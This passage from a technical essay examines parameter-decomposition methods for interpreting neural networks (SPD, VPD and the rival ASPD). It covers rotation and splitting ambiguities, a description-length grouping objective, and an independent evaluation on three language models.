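Almost every input needs all $r$ parts, so over $n$ tokens the importance penalty is $rn$ and the frequency penalty is $rn\log_2(1+n)$, whichever vectors the analyst uses. Every choice of vectors also reconstructs the output exactly, so the loss can determine the group as a whole but not its individual members, as with the 50 subcomponents in the SPD toy network.

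This affects how to compare training runs. The natural similarity between two rank-one parts is the cosine between their writing directions multiplied by the cosine between their reading directions. If each cosine is 0.7, the product is 0.49, so this measure is stricter than those used for SAE latents. Rotating the parts of a two-dimensional mechanism by 45 degrees reduces their similarity to the originals to 0.5. In 50 dimensions, the best match between randomly rotated parts would typically be between 0.1 and 0.15. In both cases, the rotated parts would still sum to the same mechanism, so a fair test would compare groups of parts as well as single parts.

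One-dimensional mechanisms don't have this freedom. In the simplest superposition networks, SPD reliably recovered the true columns across seeds. On the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds to compare the geometry of the subcomponents. As a baseline, they used transcoders with five seeds for each of four training schemes. If single subcomponents had low similarity in such a comparison, the cause could be harmless rotations or runs that found different mechanisms. Only comparing groups of subcomponents would distinguish the two.

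### Putting the parts back together

Grouping subcomponents after training could in principle undo both rotations and unwanted cuts. The description length that Bushnaq and colleagues minimise to choose the groups is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the cost of naming a group, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of each subcomponent that a reader has to inspect. A small $\alpha$ favours a few large groups, and a large one favours many small groups.

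The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks the pair at random to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, but strongly favors pairs whose merger lowers the objective most. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point at which merging stopped lowering the objective. Because the choices are random, the grouping can depend on a random seed of its own.

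Rotated parts of one mechanism are always needed together, so merging them is better than keeping them separate for any $\alpha$. Merging therefore removes the rotation ambiguity, as long as the analyst treats the merged group as the unit.

The pieces of a cut mechanism are harder to merge, because they are never needed on the same token. Merging them means inspecting both whenever either is needed. The only benefit is that having one group fewer shortens every name slightly, by a total of about 0.03 bits per token with 10,000 groups and 205 needed per token. The formula then favours merging the pieces if together they are needed on less than about 3 percent of tokens at $\alpha=1$, or less than 0.3 percent at $\alpha=10$.

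But the formula would also merge two unrelated subcomponents under the same conditions. It depends on when subcomponents are needed and how many there are, but not on what they read or write, so it can't distinguish the two halves of the cat-or-car mechanism from an unrelated pair.

This would change if $r_i$ were the true rank of each group's sum. The pieces $uv_1^{\top}$ and $uv_2^{\top}$ add up to a matrix of rank one, so merging them would always shorten the description. Counting rank this way would undo the split that the frequency penalty favours, and would also rejoin the ping pong circuits that share neurons, which the penalty is supposed to separate.

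The method also misses mechanisms that work across positions in a text. In an induction head, which copies a pattern from earlier in the text, the query and key subcomponents might never be important at the same position. The algorithm counts only how often subcomponents are important at the same position, so it would not group them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### How serious is this compared with SAE splitting?

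The problem comes back in a weaker form than in SAEs:

| Ambiguity | Can the number of units grow? | What chooses the units |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents covering a circle | Without limit | Dictionary size and sparsity |
| Cutting a part by its inputs | Up to the input dimension | Frequency penalty |
| Absorption in the weights | No | Importance and frequency penalties |
| Rotation inside a mechanism | No | Nothing in the loss |

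A circle lies in a plane, so clean cuts can split a subcomponent that reads from it into at most two pieces, while an SAE can keep adding latents. The counts found in practice are also modest. The 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed have at most 18,432 dimensions in total, and the capacity test found fewer than half that many live subcomponents. The query matrix in the second layer had only 15 of the 512 allowed.

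Bushnaq and colleagues add that they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, even after sweeping the settings extensively. These models include a smaller language model trained on simple stories and toy networks with known mechanisms. The toy networks are more informative because a researcher can check the units themselves as well as their number. The sweeps are good evidence that spare capacity rarely causes splitting. They don't show that different penalties give the same units, and the advice about the frequency penalty suggests that different penalties sometimes give different ones.

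### An independent test on larger models

The sweeps all come from the team that developed the method. In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* reported a test of VPD by other researchers, who applied it to one weight matrix in each of three larger language models. A language model acted as judge. It saw four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick out the intruder, so guessing would give a score of 0.20. The paper also measured how far the tokens that activate different components overlap. It compared VPD with its own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD):

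| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder score, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Overlap, VPD | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Overlap, ASPD | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components scored about at chance on interpretability. Ignoring weak activations didn't help much. Many of the Gemma components were active on mostly the same tokens, so they may be redundant. Deleting VPD components to change a chosen feature was typically no more precise than deleting random ones.

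These results are a warning about using VPD on larger models, but they don't settle whether its best solution is unique. The test didn't vary capacity or compare seeds. It used 2 billion tokens for each decomposition, while the original decomposition of a much smaller model used about 13 billion. It also used the same importance-penalty weight for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say this weight often needs tuning. The paper reports that VPD's sparsity terms were often too weak or too strong, and that adjusting them automatically didn't change its conclusions. Since the paper proposes a rival method, a replication by a team with no stake in either method would be valuable.

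*Weights Read and Write Features* also argues that the weights alone allow many decompositions, and that the network's activations should help choose among them. ASPD learns a dictionary of activation features and pairs each with one rank-one component, which is switched on when the feature is active. It drops both the ablation tests and the requirement that the components add up to the weights, because adding terms for these to a related method generally made results worse. The paper shows that a transcoder, apart from its constant offsets, counts as a parameter decomposition under this broader definition.

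The dependence on dictionary size returns, because the analyst again fixes the number of components and how many are active per token, and no ablation test stops a general component from splitting. When researchers applied ASPD to all of GPT-2 small, they allowed 6,144 components per matrix. In one attention head, they looked for a component for "token after John" but found a more general one for a token that follows a name. They suggest that isolating the specific component might require a finer decomposition.
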